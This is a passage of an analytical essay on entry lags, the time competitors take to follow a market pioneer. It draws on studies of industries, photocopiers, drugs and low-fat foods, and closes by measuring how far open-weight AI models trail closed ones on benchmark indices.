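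In the logistic case, the length of the slow period is extremely sensitive to the number of potential entrants. In the earlier example with invented values, each producer adds 0.005 to an outsider's yearly chance of entering and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. With 100 potential entrants, the market takes about four years to grow from one firm to five. With 30, it takes about 44 years, because new arrivals barely outnumber departures, and with fewer than 20, entry would never take off. Slightly more than tripling the number of potential entrants, from 30 to 100, therefore cuts the wait to about a tenth, even though knowledge spreads no more easily.

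Jovanovic and Wang use the same curve but interpret it as the result of copying. In their model, an outsider learns how to make the product from an existing producer, either by meeting one or by taking its product apart, so the chance of learning rises with the number of producers. They fit the curve to 18 industries, 16 of them from Gort and Klepper's histories, and it matches the growth in the number of firms well.

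The two most detailed cases are 80 years apart. The U.S. car industry grew from 3 firms in 1895 to more than 200 by 1910, an average of about 32% a year. The personal computer industry grew from 2 firms in 1975 to more than 430 by 1992, or about 37% a year. If knowledge had become several times easier to copy between the two periods, we would expect a bigger difference in growth rates. But the car industry may have been unusually easy to enter for its time, and two industries are too few to settle the question.

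Gort and Konakayama estimated their equation on their six products, in each case up to the peak in the number of producers.

| Product | Years covered |
|---|---|
| DDT | 1944–52 |
| Streptomycin | 1946–53 |
| Television receivers | 1946–55 |
| Cathode ray tubes | 1948–59 |
| Transistors | 1954–61 |
| Styrene | 1955–65 |

The number of potential entrants can't be observed, so the study used the number of firms in each product's broader industry, taken from the censuses of manufactures between 1947 and 1963. The equation worked noticeably better when this number included existing producers.

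In the simplest version of their results, a potential entrant's yearly chance of entering was approximately

*P* = 0.0276 + 0.0008 × *n* − 0.0411 × *s*

where *s* is the industry's accumulated output as a share of what it had accumulated by the end of the period. (The full equation also has a small, statistically insignificant term for growth in output per firm.) The share *s* stands for the experience and customer goodwill of existing firms. With 5 producers and 2% of the output behind them, *P* is 3.1%. With 60 producers and half of the output, it is 5.5%. By the end of the period, with 60 producers and *s* equal to 1, it is back down to 3.5%.

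At the average values in the data, a 1% increase in the number of producers raised entry by 1.87%, and a 1% increase in accumulated experience reduced it by 2.88%. The equation accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in net entry.

Firms left the market when output and prices had been lower than they expected over the previous two years. A shortfall in the current year had no effect, presumably because firms take time to give up. Two measures of technical change, the number of patents and a count of product and process improvements, did not help to explain entry. Gort and Konakayama attribute this to flaws in the measures. A patent count gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one, and the count of improvements was zero in many years.

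The experience effect gives Agarwal and Gort's explanation some support, since it suggests that the know-how of existing firms does keep newcomers out.

The effect of the number of producers is more ambiguous. Gort and Konakayama interpret it as a demonstration effect, in which existing producers reassure potential entrants. Jovanovic and Wang treat each producer as a source of knowledge to copy. Both interpretations lead to the same curve, so its good fit can't show whether the effect comes from reassurance or the transfer of knowledge.

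The estimates also describe the period after the entry lag has ended, so they can't simply be applied to the lag itself. For a market with only one producer and no experience, the equation gives each potential entrant about a 2.8% chance of entering per year. In an industry of 100 firms, the first competitor would arrive after about four months. An average wait of 3.4 years would require only about ten potential entrants, and a wait of 33 years would require only one. Either very few outsiders could enter during stage one, or each was far less likely to do so than the firms that Gort and Konakayama observed later.

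## What the entry lag measures and what it leaves out

An entry lag is the time between two dates. A researcher has to choose both dates and decide what counts as the same product. These choices can change one product's lag by ten or twenty years, which matters a good deal when a cohort contains only a handful of products.

### The start date

The entry lag would naturally start at the first sale, but records often give only a later date, such as the product's first listing in a trade directory. Agarwal took her launch dates from the Thomas Register, and some of them can't be the dates of first sales. She dates paints to 1934, though people have sold paint for centuries. She dates antibiotics to 1948, but Gort and Konakayama's figures for one antibiotic, streptomycin, begin in 1946.

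Four products have a launch date both in Gort and Klepper's histories and in Agarwal's list.

| Product | Gort and Klepper | Agarwal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1887 | 1908 | 21 years |
| Electric shavers | 1930 | 1937 | 7 years |
| Styrene | 1935 | 1938 | 3 years |
| Ball-point pens | 1945 | 1948 | 3 years |

Agarwal's date is later for all four products, and the gap is widest for the oldest. A late start date makes a lag look shorter. If this pattern holds for other products, any register dates in the 2001 study would have shortened the early lags the most, so the true fall in entry times would be steeper than the published one.

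The entry lag for phonograph records is even less certain than the table suggests. Bayus and colleagues date the start of that market to 1897, which gives a third possible lag of 23 years, in addition to 33 and 12.

A history can also start too late if its sources go back only to the first firm that succeeded, as Lieberman and Montgomery warn. Companies' own accounts don't solve the problem, since 52% of firms in one database that many earlier studies relied on had classified themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used published historical records instead and found that the early leaders of a market had entered an average of 13 years after its pioneer. A history that mistook the early leader for the pioneer would therefore start 13 years late on average.

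Golder and Tellis also distinguish the "product pioneer", which builds the first working model, from the "market pioneer", which makes the first sale. For mainframe computers, the product pioneer was the University of Pennsylvania, which built the ENIAC. Remington-Rand made the first sale when it sold a Univac to the Census Bureau in 1951, and IBM made its first sale in 1953. The entry lag was therefore two years, but it would be eight if counted from the ENIAC's completion in 1945.

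### The end date

The lag could end when the first rival makes a sale or when firms start to enter in large numbers. Agarwal and Gort end it "when entry by later competitors begins", which could mean either. In the Gort–Klepper scheme, though, stage one lasts until entry takes off.

The two rules give very different results. In Agarwal and Gort's 1996 sample, an average of about 13 firms, including the pioneer, entered each market during stage one, which lasted just under ten years. At a steady pace, that is about 1.25 rivals a year, with the first arriving after about ten months. A few crowded markets may account for many of these firms, so the typical wait was probably longer. Still, rivals did enter during stage one, at about a third of the pace seen in the first part of stage two.

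A tiny firm that sells a few units and gives up can end the lag under the first-rival rule. Such a firm doesn't affect the lag under the takeoff rule, but someone has to judge when the takeoff happened, usually years later. For the historical trend, applying the same rule to every cohort matters more than which rule is used.

### How broadly to define the product: the photocopier

The Rectigraph, a photographic copying machine, came out in about 1907, and a rival, the Photostat, was in use by 1912. In the early 1950s, 3M and Kodak sold smaller office copiers that needed specially treated paper. Haloid, the company that became Xerox, had begun selling the Model A in 1949. It could copy onto ordinary paper, but it was slow and messy and took many steps by hand. Haloid's great success was the automatic Xerox 914, which reached its first customers in 1960. Xerox was the only company selling plain-paper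 copiers in the United States until IBM brought one out in 1970.

| Definition | Pioneer | First rival | Entry lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copying machines | Rectigraph, about 1907 | Photostat, by 1912 | 5 years or less |
| Plain-paper copiers, from the first sale | Haloid Model A, 1949 | IBM, 1970 | 21 years |
| Plain-paper copiers, from the first success | Xerox 914, 1960 | IBM, 1970 | 10 years |

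The lag for the same industry can therefore be 5, 10 or 21 years. Agarwal's data use a broad definition, with photocopying machines starting in 1940. Her fitted curve, which fits loosely, gives about 22 makers by 1960, when the first 914s were delivered. The actual number of makers in this broad market peaked in 1966 and was already falling before the plain-paper market had a second seller.

Lieberman and Montgomery disagree with Golder and Tellis over whether Xerox was a pioneer or a follower. This dispute is about the same choice, since Lieberman and Montgomery say they disagree with how broadly the other study defines the market.

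Golder and Tellis define a product category as a group of close substitutes that consumers see as distinct from other products. That definition gives some support to both sides. An office manager in 1959 who wanted three copies of a letter could have used a 3M machine, a Kodak machine or a typist with carbon paper. A few years later, an office that made hundreds of copies a day on a 914 would hardly have accepted a coated-paper machine as a replacement. Golder and Tellis concede that a category's boundaries may become clear only in retrospect.

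The better definition depends on the question. The broad one suits a question about buyers, who could choose among several suppliers in 1960. For the question of how long it takes other firms to match a new technology, Lieberman and Montgomery's narrow definition is better, because a firm that could make a coated-paper copier couldn't necessarily make a 914. (AI has a similar problem, since a model may be first on one test and late on another.)

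Patents are a large part of why the plain-paper lag was so long. Chester Carlson, who invented the process, received his basic patent in 1942, and it expired 17 years later, just before the 914 reached customers. But many later patents on improvements protected Xerox in the 1960s. Xerox sued IBM for infringement as soon as IBM entered, and in 1975 it settled a Federal Trade Commission case by agreeing to license its patents to competitors. Many more firms entered in the following years, so under the takeoff rule the plain-paper lag was closer to 15 years than 10, counting from the 914.

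IBM had many capable engineers throughout the 1960s, so this lag reflects patent law at least as much as the difficulty of copying the machine. Gort and Konakayama acknowledge the common belief that patents mattered in some of the markets they studied, but they left critical patents out of their model, so it could not have predicted a case like Xerox.

### Why a short lag need not mean imitation

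A competitor may enter quickly because the pioneer invited it. AT&T, whose laboratory invented the transistor, licensed it to dozens of companies from 1952. Governments also create competitors. During the Second World War, the U.S. government needed far more penicillin than one firm could supply, so it recruited many companies to make the drug and had them share what they learned. Transistors and penicillin were both in Gort and Klepper's pool. At least five of Agarwal's 33 products, including guided missiles and rocket engines, also depended heavily on military or other government demand. A government may pay for a second supplier just to avoid relying on one.

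These cases are compatible with Agarwal and Gort's explanation of the trend, because a licence or a wartime programme transfers knowledge between firms. Parallel development is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because a second firm that was already working on the same product may have learned nothing from the first.

Rough arithmetic suggests that parallel development was common in the last cohort. *The Pre-Producers* (Jovanovic 2004) cites studies in which the average research project takes one to two years and a new plant takes about two years to build. A rival that started its research on the day of the pioneer's launch and then built a plant would need three to four years. The average lag for 1967–86 was 3.4 years, and the typical lag was probably shorter. Many of these rivals must have started before the launch, already had a suitable factory, or copied faster than an ordinary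 project would allow. Jovanovic notes that copying tends to be quicker, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which of these explanations is right.

A "pre-producer", in Jovanovic's terms, is a firm or person that is trying to sell a product but hasn't yet managed to. In one version of his model, every pre-producer has the same constant chance of reaching the market each year, and none learns from the others. Suppose *m* firms start at the same time, each with a yearly chance *λ* of making its first sale. The average wait between the first seller and the second is then

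average wait = 1 / ((*m* − 1) × *λ*)

If 5 firms work independently on the same product and each has a yearly chance of 0.1 of bringing it to market, the average wait between the first entry and the second is about 2.5 years. With 20 firms it is about six months. The entry lag can therefore be short even when no firm imitates another, and it shrinks as more firms pursue the same idea. This is often the case with new drugs, where rival compounds are already in trials when the first one goes on sale.

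A long lag can be misleading too, because the measure counts only firms that sell something, and many others may have tried to enter the market and failed. Jovanovic cites the finding that around the end of the nineteenth century, about 90% of would-be American car makers never sold a car. Half of them spent less than a year trying, but some tried for more than ten.

### Entry without parity

A new competitor may not be the first firm's equal. Its product might be worse or cost more to make, and Jovanovic points out that a firm's sales may be negligible even after they start. Agarwal concedes that counting firms treats them all alike, so a workshop that sells a dozen machines a year adds as much to the count as IBM does.

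A pioneer can stay well ahead in market share long after competitors enter. In one study of consumer goods that Golder and Tellis cite, pioneers held an average of 29% of the market, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Another study estimated that the second brand to enter would win a market share 71% as large as the first brand's, and the third brand a share 58% as large. Both studies include only firms that survived, so they probably overstate pioneers' advantage.

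The entry lag measures how long a competitor took to enter a market, but not whether the pioneer then kept its lead. IBM entered the mainframe market two years after Remington-Rand and was dominant by 1955, two years after entering. In plain-paper copiers, IBM entered ten years after Xerox, and Xerox continued to lead the market for years afterwards.

The lag also leaves out competition from different products. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, which pioneered the minicomputer and did very well until it lost its customers to personal computers. A count of minicomputer makers would not include the firms that sold those personal computers.

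Fast entry shows that another firm could soon make some version of the product and thought it worth selling, even if that firm had not yet caught up with the first mover. Agarwal and Gort wanted to measure how long first movers stay without competitors, so entry was the right event to count. The 3.4-year figure is misleading only if readers take it as the time rivals needed to catch up.

### How much the cohort comparison can bear

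The averages for the oldest and newest cohorts are each based on a few products, so one unusual product can change them considerably. An invented cohort of five products illustrates how large the effect can be.

| Entry lags (years) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 3.4 years | 3 years |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 27 | 7.4 years | 3 years |

One slow product more than doubles the mean but leaves the median unchanged. A single long lag could have inflated the early average in the same way, but this can explain only part of the fall. If the earliest cohort also had five products, their lags totaled about 165 years. Even if one lag was 80 years, the other four would still average 21 years, about six times the average for 1967–86.

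Bayus and colleagues' list of 30 products offers another check, although it measures the time from first sale to the surge in sales rather than the entry lag. The medians for its three groups of products are 22, 12 and 6 years, close to the means, so a few extreme cases don't explain the decline on that list.

A more serious problem is that a product has an entry lag only if competitors eventually arrive. Researchers could follow a product from 1900 for most of a century, but they had much less time to follow one from the 1970s. If the 2001 study's counts ended in 1991, like those in the 1996 study, competitors had about 15 years to enter the market for a product from the middle of the last cohort.

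Suppose that products of the 1970s still waited 33 years on average for competitors, with the same chance of entry every year. Only 37% would have attracted competitors within 15 years, and those would have waited an average of 7 years. Most of the apparent fall from 33 years to 3.4 could therefore come from counting only the products that had already attracted competitors.

That is probably not what happened. It would require nearly two-thirds of the major innovations of those years to have gone without competitors for 15 years, which is hard to believe of a period that produced the personal computer, the cellular telephone and the compact disc player. Even then, five products drawn from such a sample would average as little as 3.4 years only about 3% of the time. If lags were truly short, the cut-off would make little difference. It would reduce a true average of 3.7 years to about 3.4.

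The shift toward electronic products is another possible cause of the fall. Comparing only household electrical appliances roughly controls for this shift. Bayus and colleagues' list has four from 1911–21 (the vacuum cleaner, electric blanket, dishwasher and clothes washer) and four from 1935–49 (the clothes dryer, electric razor, home freezer and garbage disposer). The average time from first sale to the surge in sales fell from about 26 years in the earlier group to 8 in the later one. For the median product, the number of firms grew about six times as fast in the later group.

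This is good evidence that the change wasn't all due to electronics. But the older appliances went through the Depression and, in two cases, the war, which must have delayed some of them. The improvement also seems to stop. The home microwave oven, which the list dates to 1970, took 6 years to reach its surge in sales, as long as the garbage disposer had in 1949–54. Among appliances, most of the acceleration came before 1950, and the shift to electronics could still explain part of the fall after that.

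Entry times fairly clearly fell, despite all of these doubts. How far they fell is much less certain, because an error of a few years in the dates changes the recent average proportionally far more than the early one. It is therefore much safer to say that competitors came several times sooner by the 1970s than ten times sooner.

### Before the launch and after the first rivals

The entry lag begins at the first sale, so it can't show whether inventions were reaching the market any faster. Carlson made his first copy in 1938, 11 years before the Model A and 22 years before the 914. IBM's copier came 32 years after that first copy, and the entry lag covers only the last 21 or 10 of those years, depending on whether it starts with the Model A or the 914.

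The entry lag could even shrink while the time from invention to competition stayed the same. Suppose an invention once took 5 years to reach the market and another 15 to attract a competitor. If firms later spent 15 years on development, and their rivals worked on the same idea in the meantime, a competitor might arrive 5 years after the launch. The lag would have fallen by two-thirds, but the total would still be 20 years. The time before launch, which the lag leaves out, can be long. For drugs, Jovanovic cites an average of 13 years between the first patent application anywhere in the world and approval in the United States.

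The arrival of competitors also doesn't show when most people will use a product. In Bayus and colleagues' data, sales of computer monitors took 10 years to surge, even though as many as 69 companies were making them before then. Sales of home video cassette recorders surged after only 6 years, with far fewer makers.

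## Other measurements of how fast rivals follow

Agarwal and Gort used counts of the producers in each market. Other researchers have surveyed innovating firms about their imitators, compared the approval dates of drugs, and interviewed the followers. Some of these studies measure the time until a first competitor enters, as the entry lag does, so they can be used to test the 3.4-year figure. Others measure something different, such as how long copying takes or how fast households buy a new product.

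### Mansfield's surveys of imitation

In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first systematic measurements of imitation. They studied 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what it would take to imitate them.

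One result is close to an entry lag. As Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports, 60% of the successful patented products had an imitator within four years of their introduction. If the chance of imitation was the same every year, the entry hazard was

−ln(1 − 0.60) / 4 = 0.23 per year

and the average wait was about 4.4 years. That is not far from Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years for the same era, especially as the products in this calculation all had patents. If the average wait had still been 33 years, only about 11% of the products would have had an imitator so soon.

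The survey also avoids a possible problem with the cohort averages, which may leave out products that have yet to attract a competitor. Mansfield counted all the sampled products that had been on sale for at least four years, whether or not anyone had imitated them. But the sample is small. If 30 of the products qualified, sampling error alone would allow an average wait anywhere from 2.7 to 7.2 years.

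According to the survey's best-known figures, imitating a product on average cost 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long. The cost includes research, a prototype or pilot plant, new equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and any expense of inventing around a patent. The time runs from the start of the imitator's research to its first sale.

This imitation time differs from an entry lag because an imitator can start work before or after the original product's launch. Suppose the innovator took five years to develop a product and a rival needs three and a half. The rival enters three and a half years after the launch if it starts that day, but 18 months after the launch if it started two years before it.

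Imitation costs also varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven products, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked and that patents do not disclose.

The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, gives the estimates for 33 products. The increase was below 20% for 23 of them, but the cost at least doubled for six. Firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

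These effects are all the firms' own estimates of what would have happened otherwise, so they are weaker evidence than the dates of actual imitations. They are still consistent with the photocopier case, in which patents held back rivals for years, being an exception.

Mansfield also found that a product was more likely to have an imitator within four years if it was cheap to imitate relative to its original cost. This fairly directly supports Agarwal and Gort's idea that cheaper access to know-how brings competitors sooner. The survey covers only one period, so it can't show that imitation had become cheaper since 1900.

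### How soon rivals find out

A rival can start before the launch only if it knows there is something worth working on. In 1985, Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly information about new products and processes leaks to rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

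In the five-year example, suppose the innovator commits to development after one year of research. A rival hears about it 18 months later and starts its own project at once. If that project takes three and a half years, the rival enters the market one year after the innovator. The project might take longer, since the rival has no finished product to take apart during the first half of its work. Even so, ordinary leaks could produce an entry lag of a year or two without anyone copying a product already on sale.

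*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long new ideas take to spread between organisations in the United States. When one firm's research cited another's scientific papers, the most common delay was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These delays are several times longer than those Mansfield found, probably because a firm can hear about an idea years before it produces work that uses it.

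Neither survey of leaks compares different decades, but Mansfield's research on multinational companies does. About 27% of the technologies that U.S. firms transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries in 1960–68 were less than five years old, compared with about 75% in 1969–78. Technology was moving between countries much sooner than before, although this is not a fall in the entry lag, because a firm's own subsidiary is not a competitor. Firms also worried that rivals would get the technology. According to Mansfield, they were more hesitant to send manufacturing processes abroad than products, because it is harder to tell whether a foreign rival is illegally copying a process.

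### Drugs already in development

Drugs are a good test of the trend because regulators record the date each one may go on sale. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette (2004) measured the time between the approvals of the first and second drugs in a class, meaning a group of drugs that work in a similar way. The median fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. This is the entry lag under the first-rival rule, but measured from approval dates instead of first sales.

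The fall is even steeper than the one Agarwal and Gort found. A cut-off may exaggerate this fall too, because a class that began in 1998 had only about five years to gain a second drug before the study came out.

Developing a drug takes far longer than 1.2 years, so the typical second drug can't have begun as a response to the first one's approval. DiMasi and Paquette, and later DiMasi and Laura Faden (2011), found that many followers were already in development when the first drug was approved. In these cases the lag is short because companies were developing the drugs in parallel.

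The followers may still have learned from the leader, but parallel development means they would have done so before the launch. Rivals can learn from a company's patents and early trial results which biological target looks promising, years before its drug is approved.

The drug results also help explain how patents can matter so much in an industry where rivals arrive so quickly. The firms Mansfield studied estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by about 30% in drugs, compared with about 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. A patent on a molecule keeps out exact copies, but it does not usually stop a rival from selling a different molecule that works in the same way, and the second drug in a class is normally of this kind.

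### Low-fat foods and other recent products

Dacko, Stoneman and Kastrinaki (2015), in *New Product Introduction*, studied how firms followed pioneers into the US markets for low-fat salad dressings, crackers, cookies and ice cream. They bought launch dates from a market-research company and interviewed managers about what had happened before each launch. The pioneers' products came out between December 1989 and February 1990. The final sample has 99 launches by 96 firms, half of which had 88 employees or fewer.

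The average follower launched 45.8 months, or about 3.8 years, after the pioneer, with delays ranging from a few months to more than six years. This average covers all the followers, not only the earliest, so it is not directly comparable with Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years. The first followers in the sample launched in 1990, within about a year of the pioneers.

The average also depends heavily on when the study ended. Dacko and colleagues could include only firms that had launched by 1997, roughly 90 months after the pioneers. If launches were spread evenly over that period, the average delay would be 45 months, almost exactly what they found. Another five years of data would have added latecomers and raised the average without changing the early followers' dates.

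The interviews are more informative. When the pioneer launched, 24 of the 99 followers had already noticed the market for low-fat products, 15 had started market research, and 13 were developing a product. Parallel development was therefore much less common than in drugs. That makes sense for cookies, because a company can see a competitor's version in a shop, then develop and launch its own fairly soon.

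At any given time, a firm that was already developing a product when the pioneer launched was about 53% more likely to launch than one that had not got that far. Firms that spent more than their competitors on product development also tended to follow faster, but firm size made no clear difference. Similarly, Mansfield writes that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products early, even when they did not invent them. Research helps a firm understand and adapt what others have done, as well as invent.

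Dacko and colleagues also tested whether followers attract more followers. Each launch at first made the remaining firms less likely to launch, but later launches made them more likely to. In salad dressings, the effect reversed after about 39 months, when 10 of the 33 followers had launched. The researchers suggest that competition discouraged firms early on and that growing demand and lower risk later outweighed it, but they acknowledge they can't separate these causes.

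The study's design may explain part of the later increase. Every firm in the sample launched by 1997, so the few that had not launched near the end of the period were certain to do so soon. Their chance of launching would have appeared to rise even if no firm had influenced another. However, Bayus and colleagues cite some outside support for a real effect, a study in which established firms were influenced by how many similar firms had entered a related market.

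These four markets can't show whether followers have become faster over time, because they all began within three months of each other. Vakratsas, Rao and Kalyanaram (2003), in *An Empirical Analysis of Follower Entry Timing Decisions*, studied how long followers wait before responding to a pioneer, given that delay often loses them market share. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, the study found that followers entered faster in newer product categories, though this did not completely remove the pioneer's advantage. The faster entry agrees with the direction of Agarwal and Gort's trend, but not necessarily with its size.

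Poletti and colleagues' slope of 0.031 years per calendar year suggests that the lag shrank more slowly after 1986. At that rate, competitors would follow a product launched in 2004 only about seven months sooner than one launched in 1986. Starting from a lag of 3.4 years, this is a decline of about 0.9% a year, a third of the earlier pace. In the drug data, the lag fell much faster over part of the same period, so the trend probably differed widely between industries.

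All of these products went on sale before the 2010s, so they can't test the ten-month lag extrapolated for 2026.

### When sales take off

Sales records offer another check, although they measure the time from a product's launch to the surge in its sales rather than to the entry of rivals. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* reports that the number of firms took off before sales did in the markets it covers, so the time to the sales surge is an upper limit on the entry lag, if the lag ends when entry takes off.

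For the seven products from 1970–84 on Bayus and colleagues' list, sales surged after 6 years on average, which is consistent with an average entry lag of 3.4 years. Two products on the list went on sale around the turn of the century, and their sales surged after 19 years (cars) and 22 years (phonograph records). The early average entry lag of almost 33 years is hard to reconcile with those limits, unless Agarwal and Gort used earlier launch dates or sales of their other early products took much longer to surge. Dating phonograph records to 1887 would raise their limit to 32 years. If the true early average was nearer 20 years, the lag fell by a factor of about six, not ten.

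The same list shows that many of these firms entered while sales were still low. In the median market, yearly sales before the surge averaged about 5% of their later peak. For cars the figure was 0.3%, so the many carmakers must have been counting on future growth.

In Agarwal and Bayus's view, new firms can help to produce that growth even without price cuts. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of turbojet engines, whose sales rose while their prices also rose. More competitors can improve a product, and they can also mean more shops that stock it and more of the infrastructure it needs, such as roads and petrol stations for cars. A large company's arrival can also persuade suppliers and other potential entrants that the market is worth taking seriously.

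### Faster adoption by households

The strongest challenge to the idea of a general acceleration comes from research on buyers. Christophe Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000) covers 31 electrical household products in the United States from 1923 to 1996. It measures how long each product took to spread from 10% to 90% of the households that would eventually own it.

Van den Bulte modelled ownership with the logistic curve, the same S-shape that Gort and Konakayama used for producers. If *b* is the steepness of the curve and *t*₀ is the date when half of the eventual owners have the product, then

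share of eventual owners = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

time from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 / *b* ≈ 4.4 / *b*

The estimated time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. The corresponding *b* rose from about 0.32 to about 0.64, so adoption became twice as fast in 34 years, an increase of about 2% a year.

This resembles the decline in entry lags, but Van den Bulte could account for almost all of it with ordinary causes. Households had more money to spend, the population changed, and unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle. The mix of products also changed. Personal computers and video cassette recorders, which had competing technical standards early on, spread faster than most other products, and such products appear only late in the data. After he controlled for these factors, no systematic trend remained.

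Van den Bulte's result does not contradict Agarwal and Gort's. They timed how soon competitors entered a market, while he timed how quickly a product's use spread, starting only once it had reached a substantial number of homes. By then competitors had usually been in the market for years.

The method matters more for the entry lag than the result does, because rising incomes and a shift toward electronics could also have brought competitors sooner. With similar controls, much of the decline in entry lags might turn out to have little to do with how easily knowledge moves between firms. But incomes rose fairly steadily over the century, so even with controls it is hard to separate their effect from that of anything else that changed steadily, including the spread of technical knowledge.

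Barry Bayus found that product lifetimes in the personal-computer industry did not shorten, another exception to the idea that everything has sped up. A lifetime runs from a model's launch to its withdrawal from sale, and a model can stay on sale after a competitor arrives.

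## How far behind one another AI developers are

AI developers release their models on known dates, and outside testers usually score the important ones soon afterwards. These records can show how long one developer took to match another, which a count of producers can't. The *capability gap in time* is the time between the release of the first model with a given score and the release of another developer's model that scores at least as high.

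Most published estimates of how far AI developers lag one another compare closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, with *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The gap between the two matters in practice because nobody can recall an open-weight model or restrict who uses it.

### Calculating the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four models from its list illustrate the calculation.

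| Model | Developer | Type | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model among these to score at least 151.60. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it was about five months behind. GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, which had come out 243 days earlier, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind.

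The two open-weight models were much closer than those figures suggest. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5. It would then have been compared with Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap would have fallen from 243 days to 140. A tenth of a point is negligible, since Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157. The gap jumps because the best closed score rises only when a better model is released.

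These calculations count back from the follower to find how old its level of ability is. An entry lag can differ because it counts forward from the pioneer, to find how long the pioneer's advantage lasted. For example, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in the table to match GPT-5, which gives an entry lag of 256 days.

Epoch AI averaged the gap over many days to reduce the effect of single releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations.

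The average gap was four months under a rule that counted the follower as caught up in uncertain cases. If the open-weight model's actual score had to be higher, the gap would have been six months.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed OpenAI into reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The measured lag depends heavily on the start date. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025.

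| Start of the clock | Date | Days until DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
| OpenAI opens o1 to outside developers | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

DeepSeek was therefore either more than four months or about five weeks behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a gap of 130 days, which starts on the day o1-preview came out. He uses a broad index, on which a closed model had reached R1's overall score by that date.

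Mathematics results instead support using the shorter gaps. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, o1-preview scored about 45% and R1 80%, according to their developers. DeepSeek put the December version of o1 at 79%, so by this test R1 had matched it.

But OpenAI had published results for an unfinished version of o1 in September, including a score of 74% on the same contest. Most of the ability that R1 matched in January existed four months earlier, though the public couldn't use it yet.

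### Open-weight models in late 2026

For the most recent models, Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. For each open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. In both cases below, that closed model came from Anthropic.

| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Gap at release | Gap on 3 December 2026 |
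|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best open-weight model was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi's gap grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed. A gap shows how quickly a developer followed only if it is measured at release, because a later measurement also includes the time since. Which date to count to is also uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot opened the model to paying users on 23 October, 12 days before the date it had promised for the weights. Counting to 23 October would make the gap 52 days.

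The lag did not fall steadily across earlier releases on the same index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking and related skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). By October, the best closed models were at 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

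The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two slightly older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This is better evidence of narrowing than comparing AISI's figures with Epoch AI's, because AISI measured both periods. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't show that the gap had started to widen again, because it also includes the time between GLM-5.3's release and October.

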